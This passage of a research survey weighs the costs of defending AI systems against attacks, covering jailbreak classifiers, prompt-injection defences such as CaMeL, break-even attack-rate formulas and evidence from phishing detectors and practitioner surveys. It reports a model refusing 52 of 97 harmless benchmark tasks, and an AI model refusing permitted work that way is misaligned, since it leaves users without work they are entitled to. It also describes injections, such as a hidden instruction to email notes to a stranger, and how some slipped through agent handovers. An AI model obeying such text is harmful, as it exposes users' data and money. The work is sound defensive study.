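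Disguises also make a jailbroken model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a test of difficult science questions, but scored 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that used disguises. Because the scores under the two attacks differed so much, they worry that attackers may find disguises that reduce the model's performance less.

### Designs that limit injected instructions

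CaMeL's designers assume that injected text will sometimes fool a language model, so they restrict what the fooled model can do. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL does this. One model, the planner, sees only the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes a program containing every step the task may need. A second model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text but can't use any tools. An interpreter runs the program and records where each piece of data came from. Before each tool call, it can check the data against security policies, such as a ban on sending private data to people who aren't allowed to see it.

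Suppose a user asks the agent to send a colleague a summary of meeting notes, and the notes contain a hidden instruction to email the notes to a stranger. The second model may obey and write an odd summary, but the program has no step that emails a stranger. The attacker can still corrupt the data used in a permitted step, so CaMeL also has policies.

Planning every step in advance is also the main reason tasks fail with CaMeL. An ordinary agent can read a file and then use another tool if the file shows that the task requires it. CaMeL's planner has to choose every tool before the system reads the file.

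Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task completion vary. AgentDojo, a common test, has 97 simulated tasks in office work, banking, messaging and travel. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that CaMeL solved 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, report a much larger drop with GPT-4o, from 83.0% of tasks without CaMeL to 53.6% with it, while the attack success rate fell from 57.7% to 0%. They measured the undefended agent themselves but took CaMeL's figures from its designers, so the comparison is rough. For the median task, CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent.

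The security policies further reduce the number of tasks completed. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with two newer models. Without policies, it completed 67% and 71% of the tasks, and five of the 622 finished attack runs succeeded. With policies, no finished attack run succeeded, but both models completed only 37.5% of the tasks. Most of the protection therefore came from separating the planner from the untrusted text, while the policies stopped the few remaining attacks but cut task completion by almost half. These figures are rough because the test had few tasks and many attack runs never finished.

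Garby and colleagues built their own agent, Randori, which enforces policies but lets the planner declare in advance which untrusted data the program may act on. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the same tasks. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had changed the file. No rule based on the source of data can block that attack without also blocking the legitimate payment.

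Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL, without policies, with newer models on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents. With GPT-4.1, using CaMeL for every agent reduced attack success from 36.1% to 0.5%, but also reduced completed tasks from 78.4% to 38.1%. With GPT-5.5, completed tasks fell only from 86.6% to 73.2%, but no attack succeeded even without CaMeL, so the defence brought no benefit in this test. The team warns against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because adaptive attackers in a large public competition had found successful injections for every leading model tested.

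All the attacks that got through exploited the handover between agents, where text that one agent had treated as untrusted became part of the next agent's instructions. A new protocol that keeps instructions and data apart at each handover stopped these attacks, but GPT-5.5 then completed only 66.0% of tasks. An attacker may also change what an agent reads to influence which of the planned steps it takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts the design to agents that work from screenshots, adds a check for manipulation to each observation, which takes more computing.

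Less strict designs can leave more tasks completed. Progent, for example, checks each tool call against a policy. In an evaluation that *Where Agent Defenses Fail* cites, it cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%, while task completion fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a simple filter that uses a language model to delete suspicious instructions from tool outputs. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the filter stopped every attack and 74.1% of tasks were completed. They take its perfect record as a sign that AgentDojo's attacks are too weak. On another benchmark, 16% of attacks still succeeded against the same filter.

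### The costs compared

| Defence | Attack success, before → after | Effect on harmless requests or tasks | Added computing | Measured on live traffic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixAT, Zephyr-7B | 100% → 15% | XSTest requests answered: 98.8% → 74.0% | About $11 of training | No |
| Gemini 2.5 training, adaptive attacks | Email: 99.8% → 53.6%; calendar: 100% → 94.6% | No direct comparison | Not reported | No |
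| Constitutional Classifiers, improved 2025 system | 86% → under 5% | Refusals up 0.38 points | 23.7% per request | Refusals only |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | One serious weakness in 198,000 attempts | 0.05% of requests refused | 3.5% of the older classifiers' overhead | Refusals, but not attacks |
| CaMeL, GPT-4o | 57.7% → 0% | Tasks completed: 83.0% → 53.6% | About 2.8 times the tokens | No |
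| CaMeL, GPT-5.5, several agents | 0% → 0% | Tasks completed: 86.6% → 73.2% | Not reported | No |
| Progent, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | Tasks completed: 79.4% → 76.3% | Not reported | No |

The refusal figures for MixAT and the classifiers are not comparable because XSTest consists entirely of borderline requests, while live traffic contains few of them. If one request in 200 were like those in XSTest and a model refused half of these, those refusals would affect only 0.25% of its traffic. MixAT may therefore refuse a smaller share of requests in practice than its XSTest score suggests, but only a trial on live traffic could show this.

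A strong model may also refuse harmless work without any added defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks with neither CaMeL nor an attack present. They suspect the model associated the well-known benchmark with attacks, in which case it might refuse less in real use.

### Does safety training weaken reasoning?

*Safety Tax* (2025) reports large accuracy losses in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight model on safety examples lowered its average reasoning accuracy by 7.1 points with the SafeChain collection and by 30.9 points with the DirectRefusal collection, which was also better at preventing harmful answers. Two other models lost about 15 points each with DirectRefusal.

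These losses come from teaching a model to refuse harmful requests in general. The training pairs such requests with safe responses and doesn't search for the worst-case attack. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) likewise defines the safety tax as a loss of general performance from fine-tuning on safety data, although it traces the idea to adversarially trained image classifiers. A provider that wants its model to refuse openly harmful requests faces this loss even if nobody tries a jailbreak. Only the additional loss from training against attacks counts against robustness, and the *Safety Tax* experiments don't measure it.

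Much of the loss also appears avoidable. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes it to safety examples written by people or other models, whose reasoning differs from that of the model in training. When the researchers rewrote the examples to resemble the model's own output, average reasoning accuracy was 30.2% higher with DirectRefusal than after ordinary fine-tuning, and the model stayed as safe. Examples that differed more from the model's own output caused larger losses. *SAVeR²* (2026) instead trains on requests of moderate difficulty, with rewards that a computer can check.

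### Do falling costs weaken the argument against deployment?

A provider that wants to protect a few dangerous topics can use a classifier system that refuses one request in 2,000 and adds perhaps 1% to the computing. With so few refusals and so little extra computing, a much smaller threat would justify the system. Constitutional Classifiers and CaMeL also work without changing the main model, so a deployer can follow Raff and colleagues' advice to use a standard model and still defend it.

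Other deployers may see more refusals than Anthropic does, since the live-traffic figures all come from Anthropic's own products. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more on chemistry questions than on general traffic, so a company that serves chemists should expect a higher refusal rate than Anthropic's average. Rules that covered more topics would probably also cause more refusals.

A defence with small drawbacks is useful only if it still works once attackers know about it. Gemini's adversarial training held up poorly against such attackers. MixAT was tested with standard attacks, so its 15% may be too low for an attacker who studies the defence. The evidence for the classifiers is stronger, because people spent thousands of hours trying to get past them, but skilled attackers broke one version. CaMeL separates planning from reading and doesn't depend on a model recognising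 an attack, so rewording an injection can't add steps to a single agent's plan. But agents using CaMeL finish considerably fewer tasks. It makes most sense for an agent that reads messages from strangers and can also send money or private data, and much less for one that reads only its owner's files.

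## How common must attacks be before a robust model pays?

A robust model is worth using when it prevents more harm from attacks than it causes through extra mistakes on ordinary inputs. A short calculation gives the attack rate (the share of all inputs that are attacks) at which the two harms are equal.

### The calculation by Raff, Benaroch and Farris

Raff and colleagues compare the harm that a standard and a robust model can be expected to cause per prediction. They write A for the standard model's accuracy, z for the accuracy lost by making it robust and p for the attack rate. An ordinary mistake does harm c_n, and a mistake caused by an attack does harm c_a. They assume that every attack fools the standard model and that attacks add nothing to the robust model's errors, so the robust model is wrong on a share 1 − A + z of all inputs, attacked or not. The two models then do equal harm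 when

$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a\,p \;=\; c_n(1-p)(1-A+z) + c_a\,p\,(1-A+z)$$

The standard model is on the left and the robust one on the right. If both kinds of mistake do the same harm, the left side shrinks to 1 − A + pA and the right side to 1 − A + z, which leaves

$$z = pA$$

An attack does damage only when the standard model would otherwise have been right, which it is for a share A of inputs. Attacks on a share p of inputs therefore lower its accuracy by pA, and a robust model is worth using if making the model robust lowers accuracy by less than that.

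In their example, a standard model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks. The attacks lower its accuracy by 0.95 percentage points, so a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to match it. By this formula, 4.3% of inputs would have to be attacks for a robust model to match a standard one even at the smallest gap on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, 4.27 points.

The printed algebra contains two slips. For unequal harms, the first equation should simplify to

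$$p\,c_a z + c_n z = p\,(c_a A + c_n z)$$

but both the 2023 preprint and the published version leave out the z after c_n on the left. With equal harms, the printed equation would reduce to pA = 1, which no attack rate can satisfy. The result z = pA follows from the correct equation, so the slip does no damage.

The other slip is a sign error in the equation that adds the extra cost of training, D. It subtracts the harm from attacks that fool the robust model, where it should add it:

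$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a\,p \;=\; D + (1-A+z)\,\big(c_n(1-p) + c_a\,p\big)$$

With equal harms c, this gives c = D/(pA − z). Raff and colleagues print the same result, so they evidently worked from the right version. But D is the cost of a whole training run, while every other term is the harm from a single prediction. Suppose training costs an extra $200 and pA exceeds z by half a percentage point. By this formula, a robust model would be worthwhile only if each mistake did at least $40,000 of harm. If the $200 is spread over a million predictions, the threshold falls to 4 cents per mistake.

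Raff and colleagues' formula implies that a robust model helps more when the standard model is more accurate. At equal harms, the gain per prediction is c(pA − z), which grows with the standard model's accuracy, A, because an accurate model has more right answers for an attacker to spoil. Yet Raff and colleagues write that a robust model helps most when the standard model is least accurate, and they count this against robust models because robustness would make a poor model even worse.

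### A break-even rate based on measured robustness

Robust models make more mistakes on attacked inputs than on unaltered ones. The seven-step PGD network that Shafahi and colleagues tested got 87.25% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures right but only 45.84% of attacked ones. A fairer calculation uses the measured loss in clean accuracy from choosing the robust model (Δa) and the measured gain in robust accuracy (Δr).

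Ordinary inputs make up a share 1 − p of the total, so the robust model's extra mistakes on them add harm of (1 − p) × c_n × Δa per prediction. Attacks make up a share p, and the robust model avoids harm of p × c_a × Δr. Setting the two equal gives the break-even attack rate:

$$p^{*} = \frac{c_n\,\Delta a}{c_n\,\Delta a + c_a\,\Delta r}$$

The robust model does less total harm than the standard model only when attacks are more common than p*. Raff and colleagues' result is the special case in which the robust model is as accurate under attack as on ordinary inputs, so Δr equals A − z.

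The harms affect the break-even point only through their ratio, c_a/c_n. The number of attacks per ordinary input at break-even is Δa/Δr divided by that ratio.

Shafahi and colleagues' standard network was right on 95.01% of unaltered pictures and on none of those attacked with 20-step PGD. Δa is therefore 7.76 points and Δr is 45.84. At equal harms,

$$p^{*} = \frac{7.76}{7.76 + 45.84} = 14.5\%$$

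At the break-even rate, 145 of every 1,000 inputs would be attacks. The robust model would get about 66 more of those right than the standard model, but about 66 more of the 855 ordinary inputs wrong. Raff and colleagues' assumption overrates the robust model's performance under attack, which nearly halves the break-even rate for the same two networks, to 8.2%. The choice of attack matters much less here. RobustBench, which uses AutoAttack, lists 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy for the original PGD method. Comparing that with RobustBench's standard network, which has 94.78% clean accuracy, gives a break-even rate of 14.8%.

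If an attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the break-even rate falls to 0.17%, or about one input in 590.

More recent models do better. MeanSparse adds an operation to the network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained, and Bunzel lists it as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. The best standard model reaches 99.5% clean accuracy, so Δa is 5.9 points and the break-even rate at equal harms is 7.3%. According to the leaderboard, a stronger attack has since lowered MeanSparse's robust accuracy to 73.10%, which raises the break-even rate to 7.5%.

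The table repeats the calculation for other data and for the hybrid MixedNUTS. Every row except the first compares against the best standard model in VanillaBench and assumes that this model fails under every attack.

| Robust model | Δa | Δr | p* at equal harms | p* at cost ratio 10 | p* at cost ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step PGD, CIFAR-10 | 7.76 | 45.84 | 14.5% | 1.7% | 0.17% |
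| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | 5.90 | 75.28 | 7.3% | 0.78% | 0.08% |
| MixedNUTS, CIFAR-10 | 4.31 | 69.71 | 5.8% | 0.61% | 0.06% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 20.95 | 44.78 | 31.9% | 4.5% | 0.47% |
| MeanSparse, ImageNet (4/255) | 12.20 | 62.12 | 16.4% | 1.9% | 0.20% |

If a mistake under attack does no more harm than an ordinary one, a robust model is worth using only when attacks are very common. In a million inputs, with one attack per 1,000, the seven-step PGD network would make about 77,500 more mistakes than the standard network on ordinary inputs and 458 fewer on attacked ones. It would break even only if each mistake under attack did about 169 times as much harm as an ordinary one. For MeanSparse on CIFAR-10, the break-even ratio is 78.

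Ratios like these are quite possible. Raff and colleagues call equal harms unrealistic, giving the example of a loan-approval model. If it wrongly approves an ordinary customer, the customer may return the money, or a court can order repayment. A fraudster may already have laundered the money or moved it to a country that won't cooperate. The harms can then differ by orders of magnitude, and Raff and colleagues accept that a robust model may be worth building. They say that banks, governments and companies whose models become part of other firms' products, in particular, should take robustness seriously.

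### How the choice of models changes the answer

A deployer who can't get the best standard model gives up less accuracy by choosing a robust one. If the alternative to MeanSparse on CIFAR-10 is the leaderboard's standard network, Δa falls from 5.9 points to 1.2, and the break-even attack rate at equal harms falls from 7.3% to 1.5%. On ImageNet, comparing MeanSparse with the median standard model instead of the best one lowers the break-even rate from 16.4% to 5.8%.

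The same formula can compare two robust models when there are more than two models to choose from. The top-ranked CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard is 1.51 points less accurate than the hybrid MixedNUTS on unaltered pictures and 4.00 points more accurate under attack. If an error does the same harm with or without an attack, the standard model is the best choice up to an attack rate of 5.8%, MixedNUTS between 5.8% and 27%, and the top-ranked robust model above that. If an error under attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the boundaries are 0.06% and 0.38%. A deployer who expects a moderate number of attacks should probably look at hybrids or lightly defended models first.

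Shafahi and colleagues' free training shows the same pattern. The break-even rate rises from 9.5% with two repeats of each batch to 16.2% with eight, because each further point of robustness reduced clean accuracy by more.

The break-even rate also differs between classes. If errors on clean and attacked pictures do equal harm, the class-by-class results of Xu and colleagues imply that adversarial training becomes worthwhile when attacks make up 58% of cat pictures, but only 6% of car pictures. A deployer whose attackers target particular classes should calculate the rate for those classes.

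Δr also depends on who is attacking. The figures in the table are for attackers who have the whole model and stay within the budget, but real attackers may not have the whole model or stay within the budget. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time. If a third of attacks fooled the standard network and none caused additional errors in the robust network, Δr in the first example would be about 20 points, and the break-even rate would rise from 14.5% to 28%.

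Attackers who exceed the budget have a similar effect. If half of all attackers make larger changes that fool both models, Δr halves and the break-even rate rises to 25%. If all attackers do, Δr is zero and the robust model is never worth using, however common attacks are.

### When does training cost matter?

The extra training cost, D, belongs in the formula after division by N, the number of predictions the model makes before it is replaced:

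$$p^{*} = \frac{c_n\,\Delta a + D/N}{c_n\,\Delta a + c_a\,\Delta r}$$

For a company that retrains every quarter, N is the number of predictions in a quarter. Training cost matters more than lost accuracy only when the training cost per prediction, D/N, exceeds c_n × Δa. Training cost matters most for models that make few predictions, because D is paid once, while lost accuracy does harm for as long as the model is in use.

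Rental prices for graphics processors give an idea of D. On 16 October 2026, an index of completed rentals put the Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for AI, at $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price that week was higher, at $3.53, and Lambda's *AI cloud pricing* lists the H100 at $3.99. The newer B200 costs more, at $10.58 an hour in AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*.

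Seven-step PGD training took Shafahi and colleagues 77 hours (4,638 minutes) longer than standard training. At $2.74 an hour, the extra time would cost $212. The actual cost would be lower today, because an H100 is much faster than the processors of 2019.

The most robust models take far more computing. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, with 366 million weights, took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations to train. Their conversion of operations into processor time implies that one H100 can do about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the run would take 940 processor-hours at full speed. Processors seldom run at full speed, so a more cautious estimate is three times as long, which would cost about $7,700.

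The table shows how many ordinary inputs each model must process before its lost accuracy costs more than its extra training. The last row uses the most expensive standard model that Raff and colleagues mention, at $100,000, and assumes that seven-step adversarial training multiplies that cost by eight and lowers accuracy by 7.76 points.

| Robust model | Extra training cost | Mistake costs 1 cent | Mistake costs $1 | Mistake costs $100 |
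|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step PGD, CIFAR-10 | $212 | 273,000 | 2,700 | 27 |
| Best model of Bartoldson and colleagues | $7,700 | 13 million | 132,000 | 1,300 |
| A $100,000 model, made robust | $700,000 | 900 million | 9 million | 90,000 |

A busy online service could pass most of these thresholds within days. Training cost can still determine whether a robust model is worthwhile for a small company with an expensive model, or for any model whose ordinary mistakes hardly matter. If ordinary mistakes cost 1 cent and attacks cost $1, the break-even attack rate for the seven-step PGD network is 0.17% without training costs. With them, it is 0.63% if the network makes 100,000 predictions, 0.22% if it makes a million, and 0.17% again if it makes 100 million.

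These prices leave out salaries and failed attempts. Bartoldson and colleagues used more than 10²² operations over their whole study, about seven times as many as in their best run. Raff and colleagues point out that robust training also takes expertise, and cite a survey in which only six of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to it. A few weeks of a specialist's salary could easily exceed $7,700.

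Some defences also add a cost to every prediction, and this cost per prediction doesn't fall as the model makes more of them. In 2019, randomised smoothing took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture, which costs 8 cents at $2.74 an hour. If each mistake costs 1 cent, a loss of 7.76 points of accuracy costs less than a tenth of a cent per picture. Faster processors and newer methods have narrowed that gap, but the running cost of smoothing can still exceed the cost of the lost accuracy.

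### Which inputs are hardest to estimate?

A deployer can measure Δa in an afternoon with labelled test pictures. Δr is harder because it requires a guess about what attackers will do, but the ratio of Δa to Δr varies less than eightfold across the five models in the first table. The cost ratio could be anywhere from 1 to many thousands, and the attack rate is at least as uncertain. When attacks are rare, a tenfold error in the cost ratio shifts the break-even rate almost tenfold.

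Raff and colleagues don't put numbers on the attack rate or the harm. They sort attacks by type and by the attacker's knowledge, and describe the attack rate in each case as roughly zero, low or medium. For attacks that alter a model's inputs, the only type in which they see a realistic case for robust models, they give the harm as "Low-High", which is the whole range. They say these entries rest on their own judgment. A "medium" attack rate could mean 1% or 10%, and at equal harms MeanSparse on CIFAR-10 would be a good choice at 10% but not at 1%.

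A deployer can limit the uncertainty about the attack rate by picking predictions at random and checking them carefully. If the deployer checks about 1,800 inputs and finds no attack, the attack rate is below 0.17% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 with the same confidence takes about 300,000 checks.

A checker can see that a label is wrong without knowing whether an attack caused the error. A standard model with 95% accuracy would make about 90 ordinary mistakes on those 1,800 inputs, and a checker could easily mistake three imperceptible attacks for ordinary errors. Checks work better for attacks that leave other traces, such as a strange pattern of requests from one customer.

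### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses a fixed attack rate, but attackers may choose their targets partly by how easy they are to fool. A standard model might then attract attacks that a robust one would not, and an attack rate estimated before deployment would be a poor guide to the rate afterwards.

It also treats each attack as a separate event. An attacker who can't see inside a model may send thousands of trial inputs before one works. If 10,000 trials lead to a single $1,000 fraud, a deployer can count one attack that does $1,000 of harm or 10,000 attacks that do 10 cents of harm each, but counting 10,000 attacks at $1,000 each would overstate the harm.

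Repeated attempts also weaken the protection. MeanSparse withstands 75.28% of attacks on CIFAR-10 pictures. If attempts succeed or fail independently, an attacker who can try ten different pictures has about a 94% chance of at least one success. When one success is enough, the gain in robustness is therefore only 6 points measured by the share of attackers stopped, compared with 75 points measured by the share of pictures protected. The robust model still forces the attacker to make more attempts, which is more useful if someone is watching for them.

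Finally, the formula compares a robust model with an undefended one, but the real alternative may be a standard model with some other protection. Raff and colleagues suggest requiring a credit card or security key to use the model, adding hand-written rules, and retraining often enough that attacks go out of date. They admit that such measures can annoy users and create work for staff. If one of them blocked 90% of attacks, however, attackers would have to account for 1.7% of attempted inputs, instead of 0.17%, before it was worth also using the seven-step PGD network at a cost ratio of 100.

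## How often are deployed models attacked?

The case against robust models depends on attacks being a very small share of the inputs most deployed systems receive. Nobody counts attacks systematically, so the evidence comes from a few companies' records, lists of publicised incidents, and surveys of people who build or protect models.

### What attackers did to a phishing detector

Phishing pages are fake websites that imitate a real company to steal passwords or money. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) examined the records of a commercial phishing detector to find out whether criminals use gradient-based methods such as PGD. The detector combines several image classifiers that recognise logos, compare pages visually and look for login forms. It sends uncertain cases to a human analyst.

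In July 2022, the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages and gave uncertain results for 9,174 of them. Two team members had to look through 4,600 screenshots of these pages to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The rest looked unlike anything in the training data, for instance because a company had a new logo.

The attackers' methods were crude. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 of the 100 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and used cropping on 20. They left out the company's name on 16 pages and the logo on 13. They also stretched the logo, put a pattern behind it or misspelled words such as "password". The counts for all methods add up to 147, so some pages used more than one.

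Blurring and cropping work because they make software misread the text in an image, so the detector can't identify the company the page imitates. Phishers have used such tricks for decades, and none requires knowledge of the model.

The phishing attackers had some success, but the usual adversarial training would probably have done little to stop them. It trains a model to withstand changes of at most 8/255 to each colour value, and removing a logo changes many values by far more. The phishing records are therefore evidence against the claim that attacks are rare, but they also weaken the case for this type of robustness.

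Apruzzese and colleagues say they can't be certain how the attackers made the pages, because a finished page doesn't show whether its maker used gradients or guessed. In the slides for their 2023 conference talk, they answer the question "Do real attackers compute gradients?" by saying they can't prove it yet.

Their sample may also have missed attacks, because it contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. Bai and colleagues observed that standard models under a gradient attack are often wrong with almost complete confidence, and a page misclassified that way would never have reached an analyst. The sample still has some value, because an attacker who can't inspect the detector would have to build the attack on a different model, and such an attack might only partly succeed.

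### Why simple methods were enough

A classifier is usually one part of a larger system, and attackers can look for the weakest part. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook fights spam with four layers of defence:

- The first looks for automated activity.
- The second looks for fake or stolen accounts.
- The third looks for unusual behaviour, such as posting too fast.
- The fourth examines the content itself, and contains the image and text classifiers that researchers usually attack.

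A spammer on Facebook has to get past all four layers of defense. The first layer blocks the rapid trial queries that many black-box attacks need. A blocked spammer doesn't learn which layer was responsible, and the same post may get a different response the next time. A more robust image classifier would help only with posts that had already passed the other three layers. This description comes from Facebook's own experience and includes no count of attacks.

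Expert attackers can also succeed without gradients when a detector is easy to fool. In a 2021 competition, contestants had to alter the code of ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how they looked. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors. One person did it in 12 days with 608 queries and came third. The winning team of two used only 320 queries but took 42 days, because they waited to see how few queries their rivals used. Both teams relied on their knowledge of web pages. Many research papers measure effort by counting queries, which would make the winners' attack look easier, although it took seven times as many person-days.

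Criminals have to consider how much effort an attack takes. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that computing an adversarial example takes less effort than building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable trace. He also asked why a company should prioritise adversarial examples when its defences already miss many attacks that are more common.

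A phishing page that fools the detector must also fool a person. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, ran two studies with a total of 470 participants, using some of the 100 pages that Apruzzese and colleagues had collected. Participants recognised these more easily than ordinary phishing pages, so the crude tricks probably made the pages less profitable. But of the four types of alteration that the researchers made themselves, three deceived people about as well as ordinary phishing did, and only added typing errors made the pages easier to recognise. An attacker who chose alterations more carefully could therefore fool the detector without losing many victims. All participants knew that they were looking for phishing, so people would probably miss more of it in everyday life.

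Yuan and colleagues also describe the 9,000 or so pages from July 2022 as "false negatives", meaning phishing pages that the detector missed. The original paper reports only that the detector was unsure about them. Anyone who took the later description to mean 9,000 successful attacks in a month would greatly overestimate the problem.

### Eight publicised cases

Raff and colleagues asked how realistic the best-known attacks were. They drew most of their cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and added some prominent research papers that describe their attacks as practical. They left out cases with no further documentation and cases that relied on human effort alone, such as Twitter users teaching Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages.

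Raff and colleagues give six reasons for doubting that a case shows a real risk:

1. The attacker had an easier way to reach the same goal. Someone able to alter a hospital scan undetected, for example, could more easily change the patient's written record.
2. The attack would not achieve what a real attacker wants.
3. Existing measures outside machine learning would largely prevent it.
4. It took place only in an academic setting, with prepared data and without the rest of the system.
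5. Academics attacked a real product or imitated real conditions, but without malice, and it is unclear who would do this in earnest.
6. Outsiders found the weakness and reported it to the company, which fixed it. Criminals had a motive to use it, but perhaps nobody confirmed that any did.

The table shows how they applied these reasons.

| Case | Reasons for doubt | Suggested protection |
|---|---|---|
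| Harmless text added to malware to fool the Cylance detector | Reported by outsiders | Robust training |
| Copying a translation model by querying it | Academic, no malice, little use to a thief | None needed |
| Leak of a facial recognition service's data and code | Reported by outsiders | Offline storage, less detailed answers, robust training |
| Printed patch on a hat to defeat face recognition | Academic, easier alternatives, attracts attention | Cropping, a variable threshold |
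| Evading Proofpoint's spam filter with the help of a copied model | Reported by outsiders, other parts of the filter still worked | None needed |
| Fraud against a Chinese government tax system with faked faces | Preventable by ordinary means | Fingerprints, registration in person |
| Alleged copying of Google's search results by Bing | None | None needed |
| Added sound that fools a voice identification system | Academic, preventable, needs a known room | Registered telephones |

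Raff and colleagues accept the need for robust machine learning in the Cylance case. Cylance sold an antivirus product that used a list of known harmless software to prevent false alarms. Outsiders discovered the list by reverse-engineering the product. When they inserted text from it into malicious files, the detector judged the files harmless. Raff and colleagues call robust methods one of the few workable defences here, and note that such methods were reportedly part of the company's remedy. Limiting access would not have helped, because anyone could install the product at home and experiment on it.

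From the eight cases, they conclude that robust models help most when customers receive the model itself, so a motivated attacker can study it, or when an earlier break-in has already exposed the model or its data. The second situation explains why robust training also appears in the facial recognition case, where a badly configured web service had left data and code open to anyone.

The review is good evidence that several famous attacks were demonstrations and not crimes, but weaker evidence that attacks are rare. Eight publicised cases can't show how often attacks happen, and the selection leaves out attacks by people without special algorithms, which are the kind that Apruzzese and colleagues found in the phishing records. Knowing that an attack was preventable also doesn't help much in estimating how often such attacks happen. Better identity checks might have stopped the tax fraud,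 but the attackers still obtained $77 million.

### Cheaper protections

Raff and colleagues would rather most companies make attacks harder or less rewarding than make their models robust. Getting past the access limits they propose, such as a credit card requirement, should take more effort or carry more risk than attacking the model. Hand-written rules can serve the same purpose if they are hard to get around.

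Raff and colleagues suggest looking at who is using the model, as well as randomly auditing its predictions. If a customer of a translation service appears to live in France but keeps requesting language pairs that don't include French, the customer may be trying to copy the model. The company can then investigate or slow the account down, depending on how willing it is to risk annoying a genuine customer.

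Frequent retraining helps more when attacks take longer to develop. Raff and colleagues describe quarterly retraining as a slow way to make attacks go out of date, so it would do little against someone who can build and use an attack within a week.

These measures suit some systems better than others. A bank can ask customers to identify themselves before a model assesses their loan applications, but a phishing filter has to examine pages from strangers who can't be made to identify themselves. Retraining works best against attacks tailored to one version of a model. Blurred logos aren't, which may be why they have worked for so long. Raff and colleagues support their recommendations mainly with individual cases, and don't compare the cost or success of each measure with adversarial training in a common test.

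### What practitioners report

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Twenty-two were in fields such as finance, government and cybersecurity. Only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to the problem, the figure Raff and colleagues cite, and all six were large organisations or government bodies. When asked which attack would hurt them most, ten organisations chose poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data, and only two chose adversarial examples. One security analyst said that the subject "looks futuristic" beside everyday threats such as malware and targeted phishing emails.

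Low staffing doesn't show that attacks are rare. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to protect their models, and only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of the subject. Siva Kumar and colleagues add that most security engineers could not detect or respond to attacks on machine-learning systems. Organisations like these would report few attacks even if they received many.

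For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems. The answers included cases of evasion (altering an input to fool a model) and poisoning. The team concludes that such incidents happen, but less often than ordinary security incidents. Only about a third of the participants said they knew much about security, so some may have seen an attack without recognising it.

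*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) is a second survey by the same group. It covers how exposed models are, based on 271 practitioners' descriptions of what outsiders could see and do. The percentages are shares of all participants, including those who skipped a question.

| What outsiders can do | Share of participants |
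|---|---|
| Submit inputs and see the model itself | 4.1% |
| Submit inputs without seeing the model | 34.6% |
| Not query the model at all | 48.1% |

Most published robustness figures are based on the situation in the first row, which was rare among the participants. Many black-box attacks would also run into query limits. Eight of the 11 attacks the team compared need between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of participants set a limit in that range. About 16% allowed fewer than 100 queries. A similar share set no limit, and adding one would be an easy first defence for them.

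Grosse and colleagues suggest that low exposure helps explain why researchers find so few incidents. That is plausible, but attackers can target a model they can't query. Attackers tried to evade the phishing detector even though it gave them no direct answers. To learn whether a page had fooled it, they would have had to subscribe to the company's product and wait to see whether the page was blocked. The survey also relies on what practitioners know about their own systems, and the team warns that the real exposure may be higher.

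Participants in the same survey rated how likely they were to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers clustered around 50, and the researchers left them out of the analysis because they were so uninformative. Nobody can therefore correct the reported number of incidents for attacks that went unnoticed.

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) includes a newer questionnaire, in which participants are asked whether they have encountered a security issue related to machine learning during a project, and how severe it was. The wording is too broad to measure attacks, because a security issue may be a weakness that nobody exploited.

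### How sectors differ

Few studies cover the sectors with determined attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% ran tests on images and only 5% on malware, phishing or network intrusion. Only a fifth included experiments on real systems.

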